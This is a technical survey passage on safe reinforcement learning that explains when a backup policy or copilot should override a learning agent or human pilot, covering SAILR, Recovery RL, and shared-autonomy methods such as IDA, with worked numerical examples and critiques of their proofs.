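Many other safety rules compare the risk of the proposed action with a fixed limit that doesn't depend on what the backup could achieve. In *Leave no Trace*, the agent aborts an attempt when the estimated value of returning to the start after the proposed action falls below a minimum. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, that value is the probability of getting back. In the gridworld, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task.

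Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a recovery policy to take over whenever the estimated probability of a future violation exceeded a limit. They first trained both the risk estimator and the recovery policy on recorded examples of violations. In six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations occurred, so the trigger had usually fired, but either it fired too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough to prevent them.

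A third method needs no separate backup policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, removed every action whose estimated failure probability was above a limit and let the student choose among the rest. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, a limit of 0.05 made the student take the long way round, while a limit of 0.2 let it cross the bridge. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately overestimated risk, which let them bound the probability of catastrophic failure at every stage of training.

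Absolute and relative tests differ most where the backup itself is likely to fail. Suppose the absolute limit is 0.2 and ε_c is 0.05, and a car's backup would fail with probability 0.01 on an ordinary road but 0.9 if the car is already sliding down an icy slope.

| Situation | Risk if the backup acts now | Risk of the student's action | Absolute test | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.01 | 0.04 | Student acts | Student acts |
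| Ordinary road | 0.01 | 0.15 | Student acts | Backup takes over |
| Icy slope | 0.90 | 0.92 | Backup takes over | Student acts |
| Icy slope | 0.90 | 0.98 | Backup takes over | Backup takes over |

On the slope, the absolute test overrides the student at every step, even though the backup will probably crash anyway. The relative test lets the student try nearly any action that isn't clearly worse than the backup's, so the student might discover a way to recover that the backup doesn't know. Once the backup's own risk is above 0.95, no action can add more than 0.05, so the student can take any action.

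When no action met the absolute limit, Srinivasan and colleagues' method chose the least risky one. They found that this typically steadied the robot but restricted the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode.

The relative test lets small increases in risk accumulate. If the backup's failure probability starts at 0.01, the student may add 0.05 and reach a state where even the backup fails with probability 0.06. The next increase is measured from 0.06, so the student may add another 0.05. Ignoring discounting, 19 such moves bring the risk to 0.96 without a single takeover. An absolute limit of 0.2 would have stopped the student at the fourth move. Using both tests would be stricter, but it would bring back the problem on the icy slope unless the absolute limit were switched off there.

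### Admissible risk estimates

In practice the risk has to come from a network, a simulation or a rule of thumb. Wagener and colleagues call an estimate $\hat Q_c$ *admissible* if it lies between 0 and γ and, in every safe state and for every action,

$$\hat Q_c(s,a)+\sigma \;\ge\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat Q_c(s',\mu)\big]$$

with σ = 0. The estimate counts as 1 if the next state *s′* is unsafe. In words, the risk assigned to an action must be at least the discounted risk the estimate will report one step later. A positive σ measures how badly the estimate breaks this condition. The true risk is never more than σ/(1−γ) above the estimate.

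Overestimating risk everywhere can let dangerous actions through, because the rule uses the difference between the risk of the student's action and the backup's risk. Suppose the backup's true risk in some state is 0.05 but the estimate is 0.45. If the student proposes an action with a risk of 0.48, the extra risk looks like 0.03 when it is really 0.43, and the student keeps control.

Admissibility permits this mistake but requires the estimates for earlier steps to account for it. Any action that reliably leads into that state must have an estimated risk of at least 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.45. If the backup's estimate in the previous state was low, the rule blocks the action. If it was also high, the same requirement applies to the step before, and so on, until the exaggerated risk appears in the estimate for the starting state. SAILR's guarantee uses that estimate, so it still holds but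 is looser.

The exact risk of any backup policy is admissible. Several backups can be combined by taking the lowest of their estimates for each action, then choosing the action with the lowest result. Planning ahead improves a flawed estimate because each step of exact lookahead multiplies σ by γ. The improvement is slow when γ = 0.99, since 16 steps still leave 85% of the original σ.

Small errors in the estimate can greatly raise the limit on the failure probability. If an estimate is within 0.001 of an admissible one everywhere, σ can be as large as 0.00199, and dividing this by 1−γ adds about 0.2 to the limit.

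### An override counts as the end of the episode

When SAILR's backup takes over, the student's training record ends with the action the student proposed and a penalty (−1 in the main theorem), with no further reward. In the real environment, the backup continues to act and keeps the system safe. The student then trains on these records with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that has no safety mechanism of its own.

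The future return a student loses when it is overridden is usually larger than the penalty. If the student's expected return from its current state is 80, an override lowers it by 81, the lost 80 plus a penalty of 1. TS2C, by contrast, subtracts 1 for each step of a takeover but still credits the student with the reward that follows.

This relies on rewards never being negative, which the theory assumes. If every step gave a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, carrying on forever would be worth −100 and an override would be worth −1, so the student would do best to trigger an override immediately.

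Thananjeyan and colleagues keep the episode going instead. They record the student's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery policy's action, as if the student had caused it. Without this relabelling, the student rarely succeeded at the task. But the relabelling also makes dangerous proposals look harmless, because a safe outcome usually follows them. Training therefore does little to discourage these proposals, and the student still needs the recovery policy afterward. SAILR, by contrast, is designed to produce a student that can act without its backup.

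A student can learn to avoid overrides without learning the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies students that learn from interventions without seeing the task's reward. In one example, a supervisor stops a lunar lander that descends too fast near the ground. The student can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. A student trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay in the air.

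Pronovost and colleagues solve this by combining the interventions with an earlier policy that contains some useful information about the task, and their student then landed successfully. SAILR's students also earn the task's reward, which counters the problem in a different way. Even so, hovering would be a reasonable choice for a SAILR student controlling a lander if every route to the ground carried a substantial chance of an override.

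### Why every state needs a permitted action

An override can teach the student to choose differently only if the student had another action available. Wagener and colleagues illustrate this with a fork where one branch earns a reward of 1 but leads to a state whose only action ends in disaster. The other branch is safe and earns no reward.

Suppose the backup takes over only at the last moment, after the student has entered the bad branch. With a penalty of 1, that branch is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, compared with 0 for the safe one. The student therefore learns to take the bad branch and depends on the backup to prevent disaster every time during training, so it always ends in disaster once the backup is removed.

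Raising the penalty above 1.01 makes the bad branch unattractive in this case, but discounting weakens a penalty that comes late. If the student can travel for 100 steps before the override, the penalty has to exceed 2.7, and for 500 steps it has to exceed 152. No fixed penalty works for every task, and very large ones make learning unstable.

The relative test avoids the problem by overriding earlier. At the fork, the backup would take the safe branch, so entering the bad one adds a lot of risk and triggers a takeover. In the doomed state, the backup can do no better than the student, so the extra risk is zero and the test doesn't trigger a takeover.

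The least risky action in any state can't be riskier than the backup's average choice. Its extra risk is therefore at most zero, so the student is always allowed to take it. Under an absolute limit, the student might have no allowed action, because every available one could exceed the limit.

This is enough to show that the best policy in the modified training problem never triggers an override. If a policy sometimes does, moving the probability of each overridden action to a permitted action in the same state avoids the penalty and can only increase the reward, since rewards are never negative. The argument needs an extra assumption if the backup can do things the student can't, such as pressing an emergency stop, because the student might then have no permitted action.

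### Safety with and without the backup

Start with training, when the backup is still in place. The performance difference lemma works for costs too. The mixture's risk equals the backup's risk plus the discounted sum of the extra risks on the student's steps, each of which is at most ε_c. Allowing for imperfect estimates,

$$C(\pi_b)\;\le\;\hat Q_c(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\varepsilon_c}{1-\gamma},$$

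where $s_0$ is the starting state. With exact values and ε_c = 0, the mixture is at least as safe as the backup, no matter how reckless the student is.

The limit soon becomes uninformative as the threshold rises above zero. At γ = 0.99, keeping the added risk to one percentage point requires a threshold of ε_c = 0.0001. Wagener and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.08 and 0.2 in their experiments. At the same γ, the last two give added risks of 8 and 20, which are uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

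Their proof contains a tighter bound, because a run that has already failed can't accumulate more risk. With a perfectly safe backup and σ = 0, the failure probability is at most ε_c/(1−γ+ε_c). This is 0.89 at a threshold of 0.08 and 0.95 at 0.2, so the guarantee is very weak at these settings. The worst case is a student that raises the risk by the full threshold at every step, as in the earlier example of accumulating risk.

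Now remove the backup. The student can fail in situations where the mixture would also have failed, or in runs where the backup would have stepped in. To bound the second possibility, let *e* be the student's training error, the amount by which its return in the modified problem falls short of the best possible. Each override costs at least the penalty compared with a permitted alternative. With a penalty of size *R*, the discounted chance of an override is therefore at most *e/R*, and

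$$C(\pi_s)\;\le\;C(\pi_b)+\frac{e}{R}.$$

The guarantee on reward compares the student with any other policy π\*, including the best safe one. If *P* is the discounted probability that π\* would trigger an override, then with a penalty of 1

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_s)\;\le\;\frac{2P}{1-\gamma}+e .$$

In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 and *P* = 0.1, the first term was 20 out of a possible 100, but the proof gives 10.1. A tenth of the runs each lose at most 101, which is their whole return of 100 plus the penalty of 1. Wagener and colleagues round this factor of 101 up to 200 to simplify the formula.

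The training error is harmless in the reward guarantee but serious in the safety guarantee. A student whose return is 1 short of the best return of 100 has learned very well by most standards, but with *R* = 1, the safety formula allows it to fail with probability 1.

Raising the penalty to 100 cuts that allowance to 0.01. The exact limit on lost reward is (*R* + 1/(1−γ))*P* + *e*, so its first term only rises from 10.1 to 20. This looks like a good trade-off, but the error *e* will probably grow too, because occasional large penalties make the returns noisier.

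### The most permissive of the safest rules

A safer backup usually leaves the student more freedom. Suppose the student wants to change lanes into a short gap. If a backup that can only brake took over after that move, it would crash with probability 0.2. A backup that can also steer back would always avoid a crash. Neither would crash if the car stayed in its lane. With a threshold of 0.1, the teacher would therefore block the lane change when using the first backup but allow it when using the second.

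Wagener and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider rules with ε_c = 0 and an admissible estimate that equals the lowest achievable risk at the start. Among these, the rule built on the safest possible policy and its exact risks is the most permissive. Under that rule, a student can reach, before the first override, every state-action pair that it could reach under any of the others.

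This is because no admissible estimate can be lower than the lowest achievable risk. In the states the student reaches under a competing rule, that rule's estimate for the backup equals this minimum. Its estimates for other actions are at least as high as the true minimums, so their estimated extra risk over the backup is never too low.

If the best policy is also perfectly safe, this rule never overrides it, so *P* is 0 and the only loss of reward is the training error. The result doesn't cover rules with a positive threshold, which can allow more exploration but with more risk.

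*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a related result for systems that must never fail. Its ideal filter replaces an action only if the action could lead to a state from which permanent safety is no longer possible. A student trained to optimality under this filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, filtered students committed no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered students.

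Oh and colleagues keep the filter in place after training. Their student may go on proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the filter always corrects them. SAILR instead accepts a possible loss of reward so that the backup can be removed after training, which matters if the backup needs a powerful computer or a simulator that is available only during training.

The safest policy is rarely known in advance. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy and overrides actions that exceed a risk budget. As the backup approaches the safest possible policy, more actions fit within the same budget, so a better backup can let the student explore more even under an absolute test.

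### Two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot and a half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot confined to a plane. They compared it with three methods that train a single policy under a safety constraint. One of these, based on the conservative critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, also filtered out risky actions.

The point robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but it must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it can follow only part of the circle. The backup policy brakes. At its top speed of 2, the robot needs 2 units to stop but covers only 0.2 units per step, so a rule that checked only one step ahead would trigger the backup far too late to stop the robot before the boundary.

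The experimenters estimated the risk with neural networks, with an accurate model of the robot, and with a model that assumed half the true mass. A robot with half the mass would stop in half the distance, so the third model underestimated the braking distance. All three versions of SAILR beat every other method on return and safety after training, and on violations during training.

A safety margin contributed to this success. The risk estimates assigned a cost that rose gradually over the last 0.5 units before the boundary, rather than a cost only at the boundary itself. When Wagener and colleagues removed the margin, only the version with the accurate model still trained safely and achieved a high return. With the wrong mass, violations accumulated and the student's performance deteriorated.

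The half-cheetah earns reward for running forwards, and one of its links must stay between 0.4 and 1 in height. The experiment compared two kinds of rule. The first planned 16 steps ahead to see whether the robot could still keep the link within range. The second, a hand-made rule, predicted the link's height after the next step and intervened if it would be outside a narrower range, from 0.4 to 0.9.

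The student trained with the hand-made rule had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Students trained with the planning rule were consistently safe on their own, even when the planner's model had the wrong mass. All versions of SAILR earned about as much reward as constrained policy optimization, with orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods.

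The likely explanation, which Wagener and colleagues also give, is that the hand-made rule sometimes left no permitted action. If the link is already rising quickly, every action may take it out of range on the next step. The override then comes after the real mistake, as in the fork-in-the-road example. The penalty was only 0.1, so a student that ran fast and then lost control could still end up with a higher return. Larger penalties made students safer after training but reduced their returns, as the formulas predict.

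Zero violations during training is therefore poor evidence that a student has learned to be safe. Here it is also poor evidence that a physical robot would have been safe, because the simulated episode ended when the hand-made rule intervened, so no backup had to rescue the robot.

The experiments support combining long-term risk estimates with overrides that end the episode, but they don't isolate the effect of the relative test, because the baseline with an absolute limit also used a different training method. Testing SAILR with an absolute limit and everything else unchanged would show how much the comparison with the backup contributes.

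### Reacting to the last step's cost

A simpler trigger needs no estimate of the future. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* trains a car to change lanes on a simulated highway and assigns a safety cost based on the time gap to nearby vehicles. The cost is 0 if the gap is at least 1.2 seconds and rises to 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, the cost is 0 at a distance of 24 metres and 0.5 at 12 metres. When the cost of the previous step exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode.

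The threshold changes after each epoch of 4,000 steps:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^*-\hat r),$$

where $\hat r$ is the teacher's recent share of steps and $r^*$ is a reference rate, within a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum. The best reference rate in the tests was 5%. If the teacher has been driving 25% of the time, τ falls by 0.1 and the trigger becomes stricter. If it has been driving 1% of the time, τ rises by 0.02.

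The rule therefore pushes the intervention rate away from the 5% reference rate, not toward it. A student above 5% gets even more help, while one below 5% gets less and less. If the teacher stopped intervening altogether, τ would rise from 0 to 1 in 40 epochs, provided its maximum allowed it. Because the cost never exceeds 1, the teacher could then never intervene again.

This fading seems to help. In medium traffic, the final student crashed in 1% of test drives, compared with 6% for a version with fixed intervention settings. Its average cost was 0.11 instead of 0.28, with almost the same reward. On replayed recordings of real traffic, its crash rate rose to 9%, though the best of the other methods crashed in 10%.

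The trigger can fire too late because it measures only the present gap. If the student is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary car and brakes firmly at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. At 25 metres the cost is still zero, and by the time it becomes positive, braking alone can't prevent a collision. The long-term risk under a backup policy would have started to rise before then. The trigger can also fire unnecessarily, for example when a faster car has just pulled in ahead and the gap is about to widen.

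The paper's theory covers only the return and explicitly offers no safety guarantee. The method does use long-term estimates elsewhere. The student trains a network to predict its future costs, and a penalty on those costs shapes its policy. This may be why the student stayed safe as the teacher faded out, while the half-cheetah student trained with the one-step rule did not.

An instantaneous trigger also doesn't measure whether the teacher would do any better. Early on, the teacher was clearly the safer driver, with a 1% crash rate against 75% for an untrained student. By the end, the student's average cost was less than half the teacher's 0.25, so a takeover would probably have increased the danger. The fading threshold addresses this by making takeovers rarer as the student improves. SAILR's test would do the same without a schedule if its risk estimates were accurate, because an action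 safer than the backup's never triggers an override.

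## Copilots that do not know the pilot's goal

A teacher can put a value on a student's action because the task is fixed in advance. When a person lands a drone with software that shares the controls, the person chooses the landing spot, and the software usually has no direct access to that choice. Roboticists call this arrangement *shared autonomy*, with the person as the pilot and the software as the copilot. The pilot isn't training to fly alone, so the copilot's help is permanent.

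The value gap is ambiguous when the copilot doesn't know the pilot's goal. Steering left can be a good or bad move depending on which landing pad the pilot wants, so the copilot can't put a value on it without assuming or inferring a goal.

A human pilot also needs to see what the controls do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people doing real-time tasks adjust their inputs by watching the effects. If the copilot keeps substituting other actions, the pilot loses this feedback and gives worse inputs, which probably also carry less information about what the pilot wants.

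### Executing the closest acceptable action

For this reason, Reddy and colleagues' copilot doesn't simply execute the action it rates highest. It discards every action whose value is too far below the best one, then executes the remaining action that is most similar to the pilot's. Let $a_p$ be the pilot's input, $Q(a)$ the copilot's estimate of the value of executing action *a*, and $f$ a measure of similarity. The copilot executes

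$$\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_\alpha} f(a,a_p), \qquad \mathcal{A}_\alpha=\big\{a:\; Q(a)-Q_{\min}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max}-Q_{\min})\big\}.$$

The tolerance α ranges from 0 to 1. At α = 0, only the best action remains a candidate. At α = 1, every action remains a candidate, so the one most similar to the pilot's input is that input itself.

Reddy and colleagues tested the rule in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using side thrusters and a main engine. If the craft is falling too fast, steering left, straight and right might be worth 8, 10 and 7 with the main engine on, and −10, −8 and −15 with it off. The pilot asks for left with the engine off. The best and worst actions differ by 25, so at α = 0.6 an action may be worth at most 0.6 × 25 = 15 less than the best. This rules out anything below −5, including all three engine-off actions.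 Of the remaining actions, only "left, engine on" keeps the pilot's steering, so the copilot executes it, even though going straight is worth more.

The tolerated loss is a fixed share of the difference in value between the best and worst actions, which is Torrey and Taylor's measure of importance. Unlike ε, it scales with the rewards, but it also makes the copilot more lenient where more is at stake. If following a lorry is worth 5 and overtaking is worth 7, a tolerance of 0.6 gives a tolerated loss of 1.2, so the copilot overrides a driver who wants to follow. If the driver could also swerve off the road, worth −20, the tolerated loss rises to 16.2 and the copilot lets the driver follow, even though following is still worth 2 less than overtaking.

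The network that estimates the values receives the pilot's input and the craft's state, and the rule contains no list of goals. The network's reward combines known terms, such as a penalty for tilting, with a signal at the end of each attempt that depends on whether the craft landed in the right place. After enough attempts, the network can learn that a pilot who steers left tends to want a landing site further to the left.

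### Twelve players and four drone pilots

In simulation, neither the pilot nor the copilot performed well alone. A "laggy" pilot, an expert program forced to repeat its previous action 85% of the time, landed on target in 15% of attempts and crashed in 75%. The copilot alone landed on target in only 2.6% of attempts because it couldn't see the flags. Together they landed on target in 28.7% and crashed in 18.6%.

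The best tolerance depended on the pilot. It was about 0.5 for the laggy pilot and for a "noisy" one that sometimes acted at random. It was 0 for a pilot that ignored gravity and only fired a side thruster towards the landing site, because its inputs showed where to land but were useless as commands.

Twelve people then played 30 episodes with the copilot (α = 0.6) and 30 without it. Reddy and colleagues had strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard for people. All twelve players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with help. With help, they also landed more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often too. Players found the copilot good at avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and they thought it steadied the craft too aggressively at the expense of its descent.

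In the second study, four people flew a real quadrotor and had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. Only the pilot knew which object. The pilots rarely reached the pad on their own but did so consistently with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because of the small sample.

The quadrotor study also provides little evidence about the tolerance rule. The experimenters set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the copilot never overrode an input and flew only when the person let go. People adapted by first turning the drone towards the object and then letting the copilot fly. The study supports dividing the work in this way, but it used the value estimates only to choose the copilot's actions, not to decide when the copilot should take control.

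### Charging the copilot for each intervention

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) replaces the tolerance with a penalty. Its copilot trains on the task's reward minus λ for every step on which its action differs from the pilot's.

This leads back to a value threshold. Let $\hat Q(a)$ be the expected return from executing *a* now, if the same pilot and copilot continue afterwards and later penalties count. A copilot that maximises its penalised return overrides the pilot when

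$$\max_{a\neq a_p}\hat Q(a)-\hat Q(a_p) > \lambda .$$

So λ has the same role as ε, but the values describe the future of this particular pilot and copilot together. Using these values is more realistic than assuming the helper takes over permanently, though the copilot needs access to the pilot, or a good imitation of one, throughout training.

A suitable λ depends on the size of the rewards, so Tan and colleagues also let the algorithm adjust it towards a target intervention rate. At a target of 10%, each intervention raises λ by 0.9 units and each step without one lowers it by 0.1, so these changes cancel out when the copilot intervenes on a tenth of the steps. Another version gives the copilot a fixed budget of interventions per episode.

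Tan and colleagues tested only simulated pilots. The fixed penalty worked best. In Super Mario Bros., it brought a noisy pilot close to the best achievable score while intervening on 21% of steps. The budget failed with the laggy pilot, whose long episodes used it up. The self-adjusting version intervened often whatever the target was, so setting the target to 10% does not reliably keep interventions that low. The researchers concede that this version can't serve a user who wants very little help.

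### A copilot that cleans up the pilot's actions

Both methods need a reward signal and a pilot during training. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids these requirements by using a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove random noise from examples. The examples are an expert's actions in pursuit of many different goals, with the goals removed from the data.

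In use, the copilot adds noise to the pilot's action and then has the network remove it, which moves the action towards something an expert might do in that state. The *diffusion ratio* sets how much noise the copilot adds. With a little noise, the output stays close to the pilot's action. At a ratio of 1, nothing of the pilot's action remains, and the network produces an expert action that may serve a different goal. In a navigation task with two goals, the pilot's goal was always the left one, but at a ratio of 1 the runs split evenly between the two.

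Seventeen people played Lunar Lander with and without this copilot. Its help raised the share of episodes in which they landed on target from 1.76% to 32.35%, and lowered the share in which they crashed or flew out of bounds from 98.24% to 61.18%. But the copilot altered every action by the same procedure, whether or not the pilot needed help with it.

### Acting only when every goal agrees

*Interventional Diffusion Assistance* (IDA) adds a decision about when to help. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, adapted the value-based rule of Xue and colleagues to a hidden goal. They first train an expert that can see the goal, so that its action values are available for any goal. With $a_c$ for the copilot's action and $Q^{\pi_e}$ for the expert's action values, the rule is

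$$\mathcal{T}=1 \quad\text{if}\quad Q^{\pi_e}(s,a_c\mid g) > Q^{\pi_e}(s,a_p\mid g)\ \text{ for every possible goal } g .$$

McMahan and colleagues write this as a *copilot advantage*, the share of goals for which the copilot's action is better minus the share for which it is worse. The copilot acts only if the advantage equals 1.

Suppose there are three landing pads. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value of the pilot's action and the second is the value of the copilot's.

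| Situation | Left pad | Middle pad | Right pad | Copilot advantage | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft tilting; pilot fires the main engine, copilot would level the craft | −60, 40 | −55, 50 | −65, 35 | 1 | Copilot |
| Craft level; pilot steers left, copilot would descend | 80, 60 | 50, 75 | 30, 45 | 1/3 | Pilot |

In the tilting craft, the pilot's action is bad wherever the pilot wants to land. In the level craft, steering left is the better choice if the pilot wants the left pad, and that is enough to stop the copilot from intervening. If the pilot wants the middle pad and has steered left by mistake, the copilot still does not intervene, and the mistake results in a loss of 25. IDA is therefore much better suited to preventing crashes than to correcting navigation.

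Adding a goal can only make takeovers rarer. If the left pad didn't exist, the copilot would act in both situations. Suppose the copilot's action is better for any given goal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It is then better for all of three goals 73% of the time, and for all of nine goals 39% of the time. Neighbouring pads call for similar actions, so real goals aren't independent and the decline should be slower. McMahan and colleagues varied the number of goals from 1 to 1,000 in Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm touches targets. With more goals, the benefit to a laggy pilot shrank slightly, but the assisted pilot never did significantly worse than the unassisted one.

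When the goal could be anywhere, the copilot checks 1,000 sampled goals, which takes about three milliseconds. A single bad value estimate among them can block a takeover, so errors tend to leave the pilot in control.

The rule also ignores the size of each difference. A copilot takes over if its action is better by 0.1 for every pad, but not if its action is better by 50 for eight pads and worse by 0.1 for the ninth. McMahan and colleagues call the method hyperparameter-free because it has no threshold, but someone still has to choose the set of goals, which strongly affects how often the copilot acts. The diffusion copilot inside it also keeps its own ratio.

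### What the proofs establish

McMahan and colleagues guarantee that the mixture does at least as well as the pilot when the pilot is near-optimal, and at least as well as the copilot alone when the pilot's actions are close to the worst available. Most people who need a copilot fall between these two cases.

The guarantees are limiting cases of two general bounds. The first is

$$J(\pi_b)\ \ge\ J(\pi_p)-\beta R\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\|\pi_c(\cdot|s)-\pi_p(\cdot|s)\|_1 ,$$

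where $\pi_p$ is the pilot, $\pi_c$ the copilot and *R* the range of the reward. The second puts the copilot's return in place of the pilot's and 1−β in place of β. The first bound is nearly the same as Xue and colleagues' limit on the difference in return between the mixture and the student alone, and at γ = 0.99 it is about as loose.

The bounds are therefore useful only when β is almost 0 or almost 1, when one party makes nearly all the decisions. The mixture's return then approaches that party's return under any intervention rule.

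The guarantee for near-optimal pilots holds in the limited case where the pilot's action is the best one for the real goal. The copilot's action then can't be better for every goal, so the copilot doesn't intervene.

The guarantee for very poor pilots fails when there is more than one possible goal. Its proof requires the mixture's action to be at least as good as the copilot's at every step. When the copilot doesn't intervene, the proof assumes that the copilot's action is no better than the pilot's whatever the goal, but the rule implies this only for at least one goal. In the level craft above, the copilot doesn't intervene even though its action is better for two of the three pads.

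A simple counterexample has a left goal and a right goal. The pilot's real goal is the right one, so each step right earns a reward of 1 and each step left earns 0. The pilot always steers left and the copilot always proposes right. Steering left is the worst action for the real goal, so this pilot meets the theorem's condition. But steering left is the better action for the left goal, so the copilot never acts. At γ = 0.99, the mixture's return is 0, while the copilot alone would earn 100. The general bound holds here only because it permits a loss of more than 19,000.

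The guarantee does hold if the pilot's actions are worse than the copilot's for every possible goal, as they may be for someone about to flip the craft over. With a pilot of moderate skill, the copilot may also create a position that only the expert behind the action values could handle, as on Ross and Bagnell's short road between two cliffs. The case for using IDA with ordinary people therefore depends on experiments.

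### Simulated pilots

In Reacher, a noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets per minute alone and 3.3 with IDA. A laggy pilot barely improved, from 8.5 to 8.7, and an expert stayed at 18.8. When the diffusion copilot was always active, all three hit none, so constant copiloting is a very weak baseline. The result is still quite good evidence for the rule, because the same copilot doubled the noisy pilot's score when it acted only on the steps that passed the test.

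McMahan and colleagues also ran Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites and included Tan and colleagues' penalised copilot. That copilot used a plain neural network instead of a diffusion model, so McMahan and colleagues tested their own rule with a plain network too.

| Assistance | Noisy pilot: landed on target | Noisy pilot: crashed | Laggy pilot: landed on target | Laggy pilot: crashed |
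|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 76% | 61% | 39% |
| Constant diffusion copilot | 75% | 3% | 92% | 0.7% |
| Penalised copilot, plain network | 58% | 4% | 76% | 8% |
| IDA's rule, plain network | 83% | 0.7% | 96% | 0% |
| IDA | 83% | 3.3% | 100% | 0% |

The noisy pilot landed 25 percentage points more often with the value rule than with the penalty, using the same kind of network. McMahan and colleagues argue that a penalty discourages necessary help along with unnecessary help. This is a fair criticism of a large λ, but a small λ would permit any intervention that raises the return by more than the penalty. The value rule also had more information, because its expert was trained with the goal visible and the rule was given the nine sites. Tan and colleagues designed the penalty to achieve a good return with few interventions, so a full comparison would plot landings against the intervention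 rate for several values of λ.

### Eight people

Eight people with no experience of Lunar Lander then played it alone, with the constant diffusion copilot, and with IDA. Each played 90 episodes per condition without being told which condition was active.

| Outcome | Alone | Constant copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on target | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
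| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The improvement in landings is large compared with the variation between players. (The paper labels its error figures as standard errors, but the one for unassisted landings is 16.8 points, more than eight scores averaging 14% could produce. They are probably standard deviations, which would make the averages more precise than the label implies.)

The constant copilot was the safest of the three. In most of its failures, which made up 28% of all episodes, it kept the craft intact but prevented the player from landing in the right place, or at all, before the 30 seconds ran out. Players in Reddy and colleagues' study had complained of something similar when their copilot slowed the descent.

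IDA raised the rate of successful landings by 23.5 points but also raised the crash rate by 4.6 points. If a late or misplaced landing is worth nothing, IDA is the better choice as long as a crash is no worse than losing about five successful landings. That condition is met in a video game, but almost certainly not in a passenger aircraft.

McMahan and colleagues may also have run the constant copilot at a poor setting. They used a diffusion ratio of 0.2, which they describe as the best one in Yoneda and colleagues' work. But Yoneda and colleagues used 0.2 for pushing a block and 0.4 in their main Lunar Lander results. Their success rates rose with the ratio up to a peak and then fell, so a constant copilot at 0.4 might have narrowed the gap.

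Players also rated each condition from 1 to 5. They found the task easiest with IDA. When asked how much their inputs affected the craft's path, they rated IDA about level with flying alone and significantly above the constant copilot. This is probably because IDA acted mostly at the start of an episode, when the game gives the craft a random push, and again near touchdown, which left much of the steering in between to the player. The players' ratings of how much in control they felt are harder to interpret, because someone who lands nine times out of ten may feel in control for that reason alone.

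### From every goal to the likely goal

Requiring every goal to agree ignores the evidence in the pilot's earlier inputs. A pilot who has steered left for five seconds probably doesn't want the right pad. McMahan and colleagues suggest weighting each goal by how likely it is to be the pilot's, and much of the later work has taken this approach.

In the level craft example, the copilot's action is worse by 20 for the left pad, but better by 25 for the middle pad and by 15 for the right. If the copilot believes with probability 0.8 that the pilot wants the middle pad, and with probability 0.1 for each of the others, its action has an expected gain of −2 + 20 + 1.5 = 19.5, and it should take over. If it instead gives the left pad 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the expected gain is −12 and the pilot should keep control. The copilot can now correct navigation errors, but a wrong belief makes it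 work against the pilot, which the unanimous rule was designed to avoid.

Reddy and colleagues had already found that explicit goal inference helped their laggy simulated pilot more than raw inputs did, provided that the model of the pilot was roughly right. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains the belief about the pilot's goal and the assistance together, and uses both IDA and Reddy and colleagues' method as baselines. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) stresses the earlier choice of which goals to consider. IDA faces the same choice, because any goal on its list, even an absurd one, can prevent a takeover, while goals left off the list have no effect.

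A copilot's belief about the goal can also determine how much help it gives. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), a robot arm continuously adjusts its share of control according to the entropy of its belief about the target. Compared with two older methods that adjusted help according to distance, this approach cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% and the operator's input by 60%. But operators found one of the older methods more intuitive. That method left them in full control until the arm came close to the target and then completed the task, though it had to be given the target in advance.

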